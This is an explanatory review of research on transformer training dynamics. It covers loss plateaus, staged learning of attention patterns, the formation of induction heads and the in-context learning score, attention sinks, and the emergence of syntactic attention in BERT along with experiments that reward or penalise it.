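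If a task needs several attention patterns, the model may learn them one at a time. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, generated sequences in which each token depended on three groups of earlier positions, some more important than others. All the attention heads first attended to the most important group. Later, one head switched to the second group and eventually another switched to the third, with a drop in loss each time. When the researchers made the groups more similar in importance, the stages became less distinct. When the groups were equally important, the model learned one pattern first and then the other two together, in a single drop. So separate drops seem to require that some patterns are clearly more important than others.

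### What changes while the loss is flat

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) examined the internals of small transformers during the plateau. Their main task gives the model 16 numbers between 1 and 16. The first output is a copy of the first number, and each later output is the remainder when the sum of two neighbouring input numbers is divided by 17. The model had one layer with one attention head. It saw new examples at every training step, so it could not improve by memorising old ones.

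The model soon learned to copy the first number but kept getting the sums wrong. Within about 50 steps, it was also repeating itself, with around 80% of its output tokens identical to the next one. Its internal representations at different output positions had become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means two vectors point in the same direction), so it was treating most positions almost alike. Neither the repetition nor the similarity was present at the start.

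Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that fell on the positions needed for each sum. It rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8 over the whole run, including a noticeable rise between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely moved. Relevant parts of the model's computation can therefore change while the loss is flat. The same happens in the two-factor model, where u grows a thousandfold before the loss falls noticeably.

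To test whether attention was slowing the model's learning, they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training. Multiplying by 10 from the start shortened the plateau and reduced the peak similarity from about 0.95 to 0.6. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 made both the plateau and the repetition last longer. In another experiment, the plateau disappeared when they froze the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) and attention weights from a fully trained model and retrained everything else from scratch. The plateau remained when they froze the trained feedforward layer, which processes each position separately, or the trained embeddings and output weights.

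This asymmetry does not fit the two-factor model, in which setting either factor to 1 removes the plateau. One possible explanation is that attention itself contains a product. A head computes how much weight to give each token by multiplying two learned quantities, called a query and a key, so it still has two weak factors to strengthen even when every other part is in place. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn.

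They also found early repetition and similar representations in real language models. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the average similarity rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. In a 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. But this happens near the start of training, when models produce little except the most common tokens. It does not show that a token whose loss drops at step 50,000 was in a similar state until then.

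Attention sometimes cannot form until other weights have been trained. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, studied a small transformer that has to decide whether a string contains a particular symbol. They proved that it can learn this with one update to the output weights, then one to attention, and then further training of the output weights. Starting from attention spread evenly, a single attention update followed by any amount of output training fails, and so does training only one of the two parts. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, describe a similar order for a one-layer model, where attention barely changes while the embeddings take shape, and report matching stages on two collections of English text. Attention can therefore be the bottleneck, in that supplying it ends the delay before the loss drops, even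 though its own progress depends on other weights.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, complicates the theory further. Most language models train with Adam, which adjusts the size of each weight's update so that weights with small gradients still move. Kunstner and Bach simplify Adam to sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step and uses the gradient only for the direction. In the two-factor model, sign descent would almost remove the effect of a weak start. Both factors would grow at constant speed, so lowering u₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 would increase the time to the midpoint by less than 5%, whereas under gradient flow that time would double.

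Yet transformers do plateau with Adam. Gopalani and Hu saw abrupt learning with both Adam and ordinary gradient descent, while Zucchet and colleagues found that the plateau in their regression task lasted much longer with ordinary gradient descent. Noise probably accounts for much of the plateau that remains with Adam. When the useful signal is tiny, a gradient estimated from one batch often points the wrong way, and a uniform step size does not fix that. The two-factor model therefore explains why plateaus exist better than it predicts how long they last.

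### Copying attention into an earlier checkpoint

The experiments described so far used artificial tasks with a known best attention pattern. Ordinary text has no known best pattern, but a later checkpoint of the same model can provide a pattern to use. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tried this on Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, using ten seeds of each size. After step 512, these models have checkpoints every 1,000 steps, from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

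They used four kinds of prompt:

- completing the second copy of a string of digits
- finishing a word that had already appeared in the prompt, such as "attention" after "atten"
- continuing a numbered list
- choosing the right name, "Mary" and not "John", in a sentence that mentions both

For each model and prompt, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the model's most likely prediction. The token's probability, which they tracked instead of its loss, usually jumped from a very low level between the previous checkpoint and this one. Larger models generally made the jump earlier.

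To test attention, the researchers first ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded each head's attention pattern, meaning how much weight it gave each position. They then ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, replacing one head's pattern at a time with its pattern from the later checkpoint. The earlier weights still determined what information the head collected from those positions and how it was processed afterwards. Finally, they ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token and replaced the patterns of up to 16 top heads together.

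They excluded heads whose attention to the first token in the prompt increased from every position. Many heads develop this pattern early in training, and it is little help in explaining how the model solves a particular task.

Replacing the attention patterns recovered most of the jump in probability. Replacing them in more heads recovered more of it, so the change did not depend on a single head. For the repeated digits, the heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to copy, which are the two parts of an induction circuit. For the two names, one head initially put substantial weight on "John", then shifted most of it to "Mary".

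This is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint lacked the right attention patterns. It could already use the right information, since it was much more likely to give the right answer once its heads attended to the right tokens. But the two checkpoints are usually only 1,000 steps apart, so the experiment cannot show how long the rest of the model had been able to use that information. Other weights could have been the bottleneck earlier in the plateau. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt that they used to show the combined effect, which makes a large effect more likely.

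Baherwani and colleagues partly checked this in the 410-million-weight models by comparing the heads selected for different copying prompts. On average, two prompts' sets of 16 heads had an overlap of 0.23 (shared heads divided by all the heads in either set), compared with about 0.05 for random selection. The overlap varied a lot, and for one seed it was barely above chance. The models also improved on the prompts at different times, even though all the prompts required copying. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model might learn how to copy at one point in training and when to apply it at others. If so, a single new ability could produce drops on different tokens thousands of steps apart.

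### One jump for each row of a matrix

Baherwani and colleagues then trained transformers on a task where they could check the attention pattern exactly. The input is 16 random bits and the output is another 16. Each output bit indicates whether the number of ones among a fixed set of three input bits is odd or even. A 16-by-16 matrix of zeros and ones records which input bits determine each output bit, with one row for each output bit and three ones in each row.

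The overall loss of a one-layer model stayed flat for long stretches between sharp drops. When the researchers split the loss by output token, they found that at each drop the loss on one output bit fell to zero, because the model had learned one row of the matrix. The loss on a bit that the model can only guess is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so each drop lowers the mean over the 16 output bits by about 0.043 nats. These drops are visible in the overall loss, as in the earlier example with four tokens.

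The researchers examined one jump, between steps 2,500 and 3,000. Two of the eight attention heads had been spreading their attention almost evenly. During the jump, both narrowed their attention, and together they picked out the three input bits in the relevant row. When the researchers pushed attention towards the correct positions from the start, the model learned the whole task almost immediately, and its loss curve looked like a single jump.

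The choice of odd or even makes this an extreme case. Knowing two of the three bits gives no information about the answer, because the third is equally likely to flip it or leave it unchanged. A head that uses two of the right positions therefore doesn't lower the loss until it also uses the third. In language, partial information usually helps. A model that has learned only that a name should come next already predicts the name better than one that hasn't, so the loss on many tokens can fall in smaller steps.

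The number of relevant bits affected the difficulty in an unexpected way. With 8 input bits, the model could learn any version of the task. With 16, it struggled most when about half of the bits mattered for each output. With 32, it almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on just one bit or on all 32. This is probably because the number of possible patterns varies so much. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32, but only one way to choose all the bits. This suggests that sparsity alone does not make a pattern hard to learn.

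Context length had a clearer effect in a second task, based on cellular automata. These are rows of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The model saw 16 successive rows and had to work out which of 256 possible rules applied. The required attention pattern is simple and doesn't change with row length, but longer rows still lengthened the plateau and made the drop more abrupt. With 512 cells per row, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. Pushing attention towards the right cells cut the plateau to about 100 steps at every length. Changing the number of rules or possible cell values made little difference to the plateau in most cases.

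Part of the context-length effect may arise because the researchers kept the number of tokens per batch fixed, so models with longer rows trained on fewer separate examples at each step. But longer inputs also led to longer waits before the drop in the tasks used by Zucchet and colleagues and by Nguyen and Reddy, where the theory predicts this effect.

The plateau also depends on the architecture. Baherwani and colleagues found that MLP-Mixer, which combines positions using fixed learned weights instead of attention, learned the matrix task much faster than a transformer but did worse on the cellular automata. Adding attention heads helped the transformer on both tasks, perhaps because more heads gave it more chances to find the right pattern. They note that their artificial tasks involve fixed positions, and that patterns that depend on content, as induction heads do, might behave differently.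 Their Pythia models were also small, and the prompts were simple.

### Facts and word frequencies

The model can answer all four Pythia prompts from the text they contain. Many other tokens depend on facts the model has stored, such as where a person was born, or on how often one word follows another. The patching results provide little evidence about these tokens, and other studies suggest that attention is at most part of the explanation.

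In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on invented biographies. Each person had a birthplace, a university, an employer and three other attributes, and the researchers measured the loss on those details in newly worded sentences. The models first learned how common each answer was overall, such as how often each birthplace appeared. The loss then stayed flat, sometimes for a long time, before the models began to link details to individual people.

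The plateau also depended on attention. When the researchers trained a new model with attention patterns taken from one that had passed the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than untrained ones, probably because they focused on the words that indicated the type of detail to come and gave too little weight to the person's name.

But the plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. Zucchet and colleagues take this as support for a statistical explanation. A model has to see the same person several times before it can tell that the details belong to that person, and this takes longer when there are more people. A similar plateau appeared in recurrent networks, which process text in order and do not use attention. After the plateau, the average loss fell gradually, but this does not show whether the models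 learned each fact gradually.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about fictional people and places into the training data of partly trained OLMo models, either once or ten times at intervals of 100 training steps. The log-probability of the relevant words rose soon after each appearance and then partly fell back, but the gains built up over ten appearances. Since every fact appeared on the same schedule, averaging over them did not hide differences in timing, and the result looks much more like a series of small drops in loss than one large drop.

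These models had already trained on at least 170 billion tokens, so they may have had the necessary attention patterns in place. If that is right, the loss on early facts could plateau for a long time while the model learns how to retrieve facts at all, but the loss on later facts would fall a little each time they appeared. It also means that a drop can be sudden without feedback between weights. If a fact first appears in the training data at step 100,000, the loss on a token that depends on it may fall within a few dozen steps because the model could not have known the fact before. However, *LMEnt* (2025), a set of models and data for tracing knowledge back to its source, found that how often a fact appears does not by itself determine when a model learns or forgets it.

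Memorising can also compete with attention. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the model could copy a label from the context or remember it from earlier training. Their theory treats the two as separate parts of the network, each of which reduces the error left for the other to learn from. With fewer than about 10,000 different items, the model memorised the labels and never learned to copy them. A token that the model could predict either way might therefore never have the sudden drop that learning to copy would have caused.

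For word frequency, the available theory is Kunstner and Bach's linear model, which predicts an exponential decline with no plateau. Going from 10% to 90% of that decline always takes about 3.2 times as long as completing the first half, so the drop would not count as sudden even for a rare word learned very late. However, the linear model has a single layer of weights, while a transformer passes even a simple association between two words through both its embeddings and its output weights, making it a product of two factors. Whether this produces a noticeable plateau for rare words late in training is an open question, and the answer depends on how large those weights are when the transformer starts to learn the association.

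## What happens to individual tokens when induction heads form?

When induction heads form, the loss falls on tokens that continue a sequence already seen in the text, and rises on some tokens that depart from the earlier sequence. The loss changes much less on tokens with nothing earlier to copy. Repetition is so common in long texts that the average loss also falls faster for a short period early in training.

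### How the circuit copies a name

To predict the second "Marsh" in the invented sentence from earlier, the model has to find what followed the first "Dr". Looking for an earlier "Dr" is not enough, because that leads to "Dr" itself and not to the word after it. Two attention heads in different layers solve the problem:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The vector at the first "Marsh" now also records that "Dr" came before it.
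2. In a later layer, the induction head, working at the second "Dr", looks for a position whose recorded predecessor is "Dr". It finds the first "Marsh", attends to it and raises the probability that "Marsh" comes next.

The circuit does not depend on which words are involved, so it also works on names the model has never seen. The induction head can only use information about each token's predecessor if an earlier layer has written it, so an ordinary transformer with one attention layer cannot form this circuit.

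*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies these heads by showing the model a sequence of random tokens twice. Because the tokens are random, word associations stored in the weights don't help predict them. In the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy and raises the probability that it comes next. The head's prefix-matching score is the share of its attention that goes to that token.

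### The in-context learning score

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, each trained once, and ran more than 50,000 ablations, in which they removed an attention head and measured the effect. They saved checkpoints of the small models, which had one to six layers, every 50 steps over about 10 billion tokens of training. The larger models had 13 million to 13 billion weights and only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, mostly saved at every doubling of the step count.

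To measure how much a model benefits from having more text to look back on, they defined

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

with both losses averaged over many texts. The score is normally negative, because later tokens are easier to predict. In models with at least two layers, the gap between the two losses was less than 0.15 nats early in training. It grew to about 0.4 nats in a window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, then stayed there. Prefix-matching scores rose abruptly in the same window.

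A two-layer model and one with 13 billion weights had nearly the same final score, but they may not use context equally well. Larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. This lowers the loss at both token 50 and token 500, so it cancels out in the subtraction.

The window is less sudden than it looks on a plot of the whole run. It is 2.5 billion tokens long and centred on 3.75 billion, so its width is about 0.67 of the elapsed training. That ratio is close to that of the two-factor model and far above the limit of 0.05 for "Marsh" in the invented table. But in the larger models, the window is about as long as the gap between neighbouring checkpoints, so the change could have been much faster.

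### All the losses as one vector

Olsson and colleagues also recorded the loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, at every checkpoint. The losses at each checkpoint form a vector, or a point in a 10,000-dimensional space, and training traces a path through that space. The researchers drew this path in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points differ most.

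In models with at least two layers, the path turned sharply during the window, so training had begun to lower the loss on a different mix of tokens. The path would have stayed straight if training had kept lowering the same losses in the same proportions. The average loss cannot show such a turn directly because it measures movement only along the direction in which every token's loss falls equally.

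### Which tokens improve and which get worse

To see which tokens were responsible, the researchers compared the losses at the start and end of the window on the opening of a Harry Potter book. Most of the changes were on tokens that were repeated in the passage. They plotted the trajectories of two tokens:

- **"leys" in "The Dursleys".** The model splits this phrase into four tokens, and it occurs several times in the passage. The loss on "leys" fell dramatically during the window, because the model could now copy the ending from an earlier occurrence.
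- **"Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter".** Both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley". The loss on "Potter" rose during the window, because the model now expected another "Dursley".

This is a single passage, but the researchers report a similar change in all their models with more than one layer.

Copying can lower the average loss even though it makes some predictions worse. Suppose that a model gave the copied token a probability of 1% before it had induction heads. Afterwards, it gives the token a probability equal to how often copying turns out to be right, and shrinks all other probabilities in proportion. The changes in loss, in nats, would then be:

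| How often copying is right | Change when right | Change when wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.30 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| 30% | −3.40 | +0.35 | −0.78 |
| 50% | −3.91 | +0.68 | −1.61 |
| 90% | −4.50 | +2.29 | −3.82 |

As copying becomes more reliable, exceptions become rarer, but each one adds more to the loss. We should therefore expect a rise in loss like the one on "Potter" from a model that is improving overall.

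Some tokens that could be copied do not improve in the window. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in Pythia models. Yet the 410-million-weight Pythia model described earlier could not complete a repeated string of numbers for most of its training. This fits the suggestion by Baherwani and colleagues that a model may learn how to copy before it learns when to copy.

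### Why the average loss shows a bump

In the aggregate loss, the change appears as a small bump, where the loss falls more steeply than just before or just after. Olsson and colleagues note that this is the only place where the curve is not convex; everywhere else, the decline keeps slowing.

The in-context learning score gives a rough idea of the size of the change. The loss at token 500 fell by at least 0.25 nats more than the loss at token 50. The models process 8,192 tokens at a time, so about 94% of tokens come after position 500. If the loss on those tokens fell about as much as at token 500, the change lowered the mean loss by roughly a quarter of a nat, about eight times the 0.03-nat fall in the earlier example.

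A drop of a quarter of a nat makes only a bump in the loss curve because the average loss is still falling fast at this stage. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the average loss fell by about 0.6 nats between steps 1,000 and 2,000 (2.1 to 4.2 billion tokens), even though its induction heads had probably already formed.

Whether the drops cause a visible bump in the loss curve depends on their timing as well as their size. In the small models, the change took place between about 1 and 3 billion tokens, so a drop of a quarter of a nat would add about 0.125 nats per billion tokens to the decline. If models instead learned to copy each kind of phrase separately, and those drops were spread evenly over the full 10 billion tokens, they would add only 0.025 nats per billion and probably cause no visible bump. The drops come close together because many tokens depend on the same circuit.

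### Changing when the circuit can form

Some other change could cause the bump, the better use of context and the new induction heads to appear together. Olsson and colleagues found that the timing did not match any scheduled change in training settings, and they saw the same pattern in small models trained only on books. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads, little improvement in the score and no turn in the path of their losses. But one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many ways, so the researchers also made a more specific change to the architecture.

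The change affects the keys, which together with the queries determine how much attention each position gets. In the altered models, which Olsson and colleagues call "smeared key" models, each key is a mixture:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s between 0 and 1. The key at "Marsh" can now contain information about "Dr" without a previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction.

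With this change, one-layer models did go through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than ordinary ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that point, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. The smeared-key experiment is better evidence of causation because it intervenes before training, but it is not conclusive, since access to the previous token could help with things other than induction.

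The ablations still show that in small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. The evidence is weaker for small models that also have feedforward layers, where some in-context learning could come from interactions between the two kinds of layer. The six-layer attention-only model had an unexplained exception, a head that developed late in training and was not an induction head. Removing it changed the per-token losses much as undoing the transition would.

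*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) confirms the causal link in a much simpler model, a minimal transformer whose training can be reduced to 19 parameters. Three of these grow much larger than the others. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the matching label, and the third outputs that label. Together they form an induction head, and their growth drives the drop in loss. The head formed just as early or slightly earlier without the other 16 parameters. As in the three-factor model described earlier, the need for all three to grow together may help explain the drop.

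### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 50 to 350 million weights on a billion tokens each, with different batch and context sizes. They dated the start of induction by fitting three straight segments to the best prefix-matching score and taking the first bend. After adding six Pythia models, they had 35 in total and fitted the formula

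U ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of training steps before induction heads start to form, B is the number of text sequences in a batch, and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. Varying model size from 50 million to about 7 billion weights made no significant difference.

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps before induction heads start to form by about 23%, but raises the number of tokens by about 55%. Doubling the context length cuts the steps by about 35% and raises the tokens by about 30%. In the artificial tasks that Zucchet and colleagues studied, longer inputs made learning start later because the relevant item was harder to find. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer sequences of ordinary text can speed this up because they provide more tokens per step and contain more repetition.

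For Pythia's settings, the formula predicts that induction heads start forming near step 400. This fits measurements in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), which divided each head's attention to the correct position by its average attention elsewhere. In the Pythia model with a billion weights, the head that would end up strongest had a ratio of about 4 at step 512, but by step 1,000 the model had a head with a ratio of about 125. This is not an independent test of the formula, because Aoyama and colleagues used the same Pythia model to fit it.

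The formula is less accurate for the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained. Those models saw about a million tokens per step in sequences of 8,192, so the formula predicts a start at roughly 0.4 billion tokens, but the observed change began at around 1 billion. One possible reason is that the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens. The sequences were also four times longer than any used to fit the formula, and Aoyama and colleagues suspect that very long contexts can delay induction heads. The two studies also dated the change differently.

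The timing varied little between seeds. Across six combinations of batch and context size, with three seeds each, the standard deviation of the starting step was about 2% to 16%. The drops that Baherwani and colleagues studied came at much less predictable times. Ordinary text may give a model so many opportunities to learn copying that the timing depends less on chance.

### How much repetition is needed

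Models trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues suspected that such short sequences contain too little repetition, so they generated artificial text in which they could control two quantities:

- **Frequency** is the share of positions at which the current token has appeared before.
- **Reliability** is how often the token that followed it before then follows again.

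The experiment used 60 models trained on different combinations of frequency and reliability. When frequency was 10%, induction heads formed if reliability was at least 30%. When reliability was 10%, induction heads never formed, however high the frequency.

Frequency times reliability gives the share of positions where copying would be right. That share is 5% both for a frequency of 10% with a reliability of 50% and for a frequency of 50% with a reliability of 10%, but only the first combination produced induction heads. The table above may partly explain the difference. Copying would lower the mean loss by 0.10 × 1.61, or about 0.16 nats, in the first case, and by 0.50 × 0.14, or about 0.07 nats, in the second. The exact figures depend on the assumed starting probability of 1%.

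In a separate experiment on natural text, the researchers kept the batch and context size fixed and changed the share of sequences with a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made induction heads stronger and made them develop faster once they had started to form, but it did not significantly affect when they started. In natural text, the frequency and reliability of repetition rise with sequence length, and very few 1,024-token sequences have no repeated pair. This is part of why the transition affects enough tokens to show in the average loss.

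### Other attention heads in other models

Xu compared up to ten checkpoints from each of three models: Pythia and OLMo, each with about a billion weights, and OLMoE, which has 7 billion but uses only about a billion for each token. Induction heads formed early in all three. The models differed mainly in their attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. The table shows the share of all heads that were attention sinks.

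| Tokens of training | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 billion | 11% | – | – |
| 20–23 billion | – | 0% | 4% |
| About 80 billion | 46% | – | – |
| 104–117 billion | – | 7% | 42% |
| 264 billion | – | 70% | – |
| 300–419 billion | 58% | – | 51% |
| End of training | 58% | 81% | 76% |

In OLMo, most sinks appeared between two neighbouring checkpoints, while in the other two models the share rose over a much longer period. Xu calls the OLMo change a sharp phase transition, but the amount of training more than doubled between those checkpoints, so the data do not show a sharp change by the width measure. OLMo and OLMoE trained on similar data, which suggests that architecture affects how quickly sinks form, although Xu had only one run of each model.

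The same comparison cannot show how suddenly induction heads formed in OLMo or OLMoE, because their first public checkpoints come after 2 billion and 20 billion tokens, respectively. One of OLMo's three final induction heads already passed Xu's test at the first checkpoint. Aoyama and colleagues used Pythia because they expected OLMo's checkpoints to start too late.

Xu also found that models replace many of their induction heads later in training. The first set of heads to pass the test and the final set overlapped by only about 0.3, on the same measure used for the copying prompts. The two strongest early heads in OLMoE lost almost all of their induction pattern. Copying still got worse when Xu removed one of them from the finished model, because that head had switched to finding earlier occurrences of the current token, which also helps induction. The loss on a copied token could therefore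 stay low while the heads that help copy it change.

Some other heads appear much later than induction heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) tracked retrieval heads, which fetch information from distant parts of a long text, across 45 checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model. The model had about 100 of them for the first 2 trillion tokens, and then the number rose sharply to between 300 and 449. This was a single run, so the timing and sharpness of the rise may depend on its training settings.

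### How much in-context learning depends on induction heads in large models

Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence for large models as medium and mostly correlational. They did not remove heads from their larger models, and with only 15 checkpoints, two changes appearing together is weaker evidence that they are linked. As an alternative explanation, they suggest that models may learn a general ability to combine heads across layers in the same window, which would enable other useful circuits as well as induction.

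Some heads in the largest model studied copied random sequences and also performed more abstract tasks. One attended to the matching words in another language while the model translated. Another helped to label pairs such as "purple frog" by finding earlier pairs of the same kind, and put about 65% of its attention on correct examples. These cases show that induction heads can contribute to more than literal copying, but they don't show how much of in-context learning the heads account for.

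Later ablations show that the answer depends on the definition of "in-context learning". The term can mean better prediction of later tokens, which the score above measures, or few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from a few examples in its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt tested both in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, comparing induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task the examples demonstrate. Many heads do some of both, so when Yin and Steinhardt removed heads of one type, they left the strongest heads of the other type in place.

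Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy much more than removing induction heads did. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced it about as little as removing random heads. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads had the larger effect on the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, although the effects of removing the two types became more similar as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either type affected this difference little more than removing random heads.

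Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in models of up to 3 billion weights. Removing induction heads did increasing harm as the text went on. Removing function-vector heads did more harm at early positions, and the harm then levelled off. In the ordinary 3-billion-weight model, function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads, even for later tokens.

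The in-context learning score has a weakness, because a head that lowers the loss by the same amount at tokens 50 and 500 doesn't change the score, however useful the head is. The score therefore favours heads whose benefit grows with the length of the text, such as induction heads.

Induction heads clearly help large models predict later tokens, but the evidence does not show that they account for most in-context learning. They may still matter for how few-shot learning develops. In the Pythia models Yin and Steinhardt studied, few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, while function-vector heads emerged much later, around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed from function-vector heads into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.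 They propose testing this by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

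## What happens when a masked model learns syntactic attention?

In BERT, a masked model, some attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. This specialisation, called syntactic attention structure, appears abruptly fairly early in training, and accuracy on a grammar test rises soon afterwards. The average loss curve drops steeply over the same period, but it does not show that two changes occurred, one after the other.

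### Reading attention as a parse

A dependency parse links each word in a sentence to the word it modifies or completes, called its parent. In "The small bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "builds". The main verb, "builds", has no parent.

To compare attention with a parse, Chen and colleagues adapted a method from Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?* Each attention head makes a guess at the parent of every word i:

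guess(i) = the word j with the largest value of max(α_ij, α_ji)

Here α_ij is the attention weight from word i to word j, so the guessed parent of word i is the word with the largest attention weight to or from i. For each type of relation, the researchers then pick the head whose guesses are most accurate. The unlabeled attachment score is the share of words whose parent the chosen heads guess correctly. The guesses below are invented.

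| Word | Parent | Relation | Guess of the best head for that relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | bird | determiner | bird |
| small | bird | adjective | bird |
| bird | builds | subject | nests (wrong) |
| ugly | nests | adjective | nests |
| nests | builds | object | builds |

Four of the five guesses are right, so the score is 80%.

In a fully trained BERT with 144 heads, Clark and colleagues found one head that linked direct objects to their verbs 86.8% of the time and another that linked determiners to their nouns 94.3% of the time. But no head did well across all relations; the best scored 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for always guessing the next word. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) also found heads that specialized in single relations, but none that could parse whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline.

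The attachment score is generous because the researchers use the correct parse both to choose the heads and to decide which head to consult for each word. Heads can also score well by attending to neighbouring words. In the text that Clark and colleagues used, guessing that the parent is always the next word is right for 52% of determiners and 68% of adjectives. Some of a sudden rise in the score could therefore come from heads that have learned only to attend to the next word.

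### Testing grammar with pairs of sentences

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, built a grammar test from 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is acceptable:

- "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla"
- "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs"
- "Carlos said that Lori helped him" and "Carlos said that Lori helped himself"

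A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Warstadt and colleagues generated the sentences from templates, so some are odd, but both sentences in a pair are equally odd. A simple model that predicts each word from the previous four scored 61.2%, GPT-2 scored 81.5%, and individual people agreed with the intended answers 88.6% of the time.

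### Two transitions in one drop

Chen and colleagues trained BERT-Base, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, on Wikipedia and a collection of books. They ran three seeds and analysed checkpoints up to step 300,000, because some runs became numerically unstable after that. Each step used 256 sequences of 512 tokens.

In all three runs, the average loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, or 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. If the drop takes up that whole interval, its width is about 0.4 of the elapsed training. That is somewhat narrower than the window in which induction heads formed, but much wider than the sharpest drops in artificial tasks.

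The attachment score rose sharply as the loss began to fall, then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and accuracy on BLiMP started to climb. Chen and colleagues date the two changes with the break-point formula described earlier, and call them the structure onset and the capabilities onset. Accuracy on most grammar tests improved clearly at the capabilities onset, although on some it dipped at the structure onset.

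Between the two onsets, the model's internal representations also became more complex, as measured by the number of independent directions in which they vary. This number fell for most of training. Chen and colleagues interpret the temporary rise as a sign that the model was rapidly taking in new information.

The researchers also checked whether the changes looked abrupt only because the optimiser had started taking larger steps. The changes remained abrupt when the researchers plotted them against the distance the weights had travelled instead of the number of steps. They also remained abrupt when continuous measures replaced both accuracy scores, which addresses one common objection to claims of sudden learning.

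Five public BERT runs from another project fit the same account. Their attachment scores had risen and levelled off by about step 20,000, and grammar accuracy seems to have risen by then too, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show which rose first.

### Rewarding and penalising syntactic attention

One change coming before another does not show that it caused it. Chen and colleagues therefore trained models with an extra term in the loss:

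L = L_masked + λ × Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over all pairs of words that the parse links directly. For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight from i to j in any head plus the largest from j to i in any head. A positive λ penalises attention between grammatically related words, and a negative λ rewards it. Because γ uses the largest weight across all heads, moving the same attention pattern to another head does not avoid the penalty.

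The table gives averages over three seeds for four versions of the model. The loss excludes the extra term. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. The researchers trained each model further on these tasks before testing it.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 | GLUE, step 100,000 | GLUE, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
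| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% | 74% | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% | 59% | 63% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% | 69% | 73% |
| Penalised until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% | 74% | 75% |

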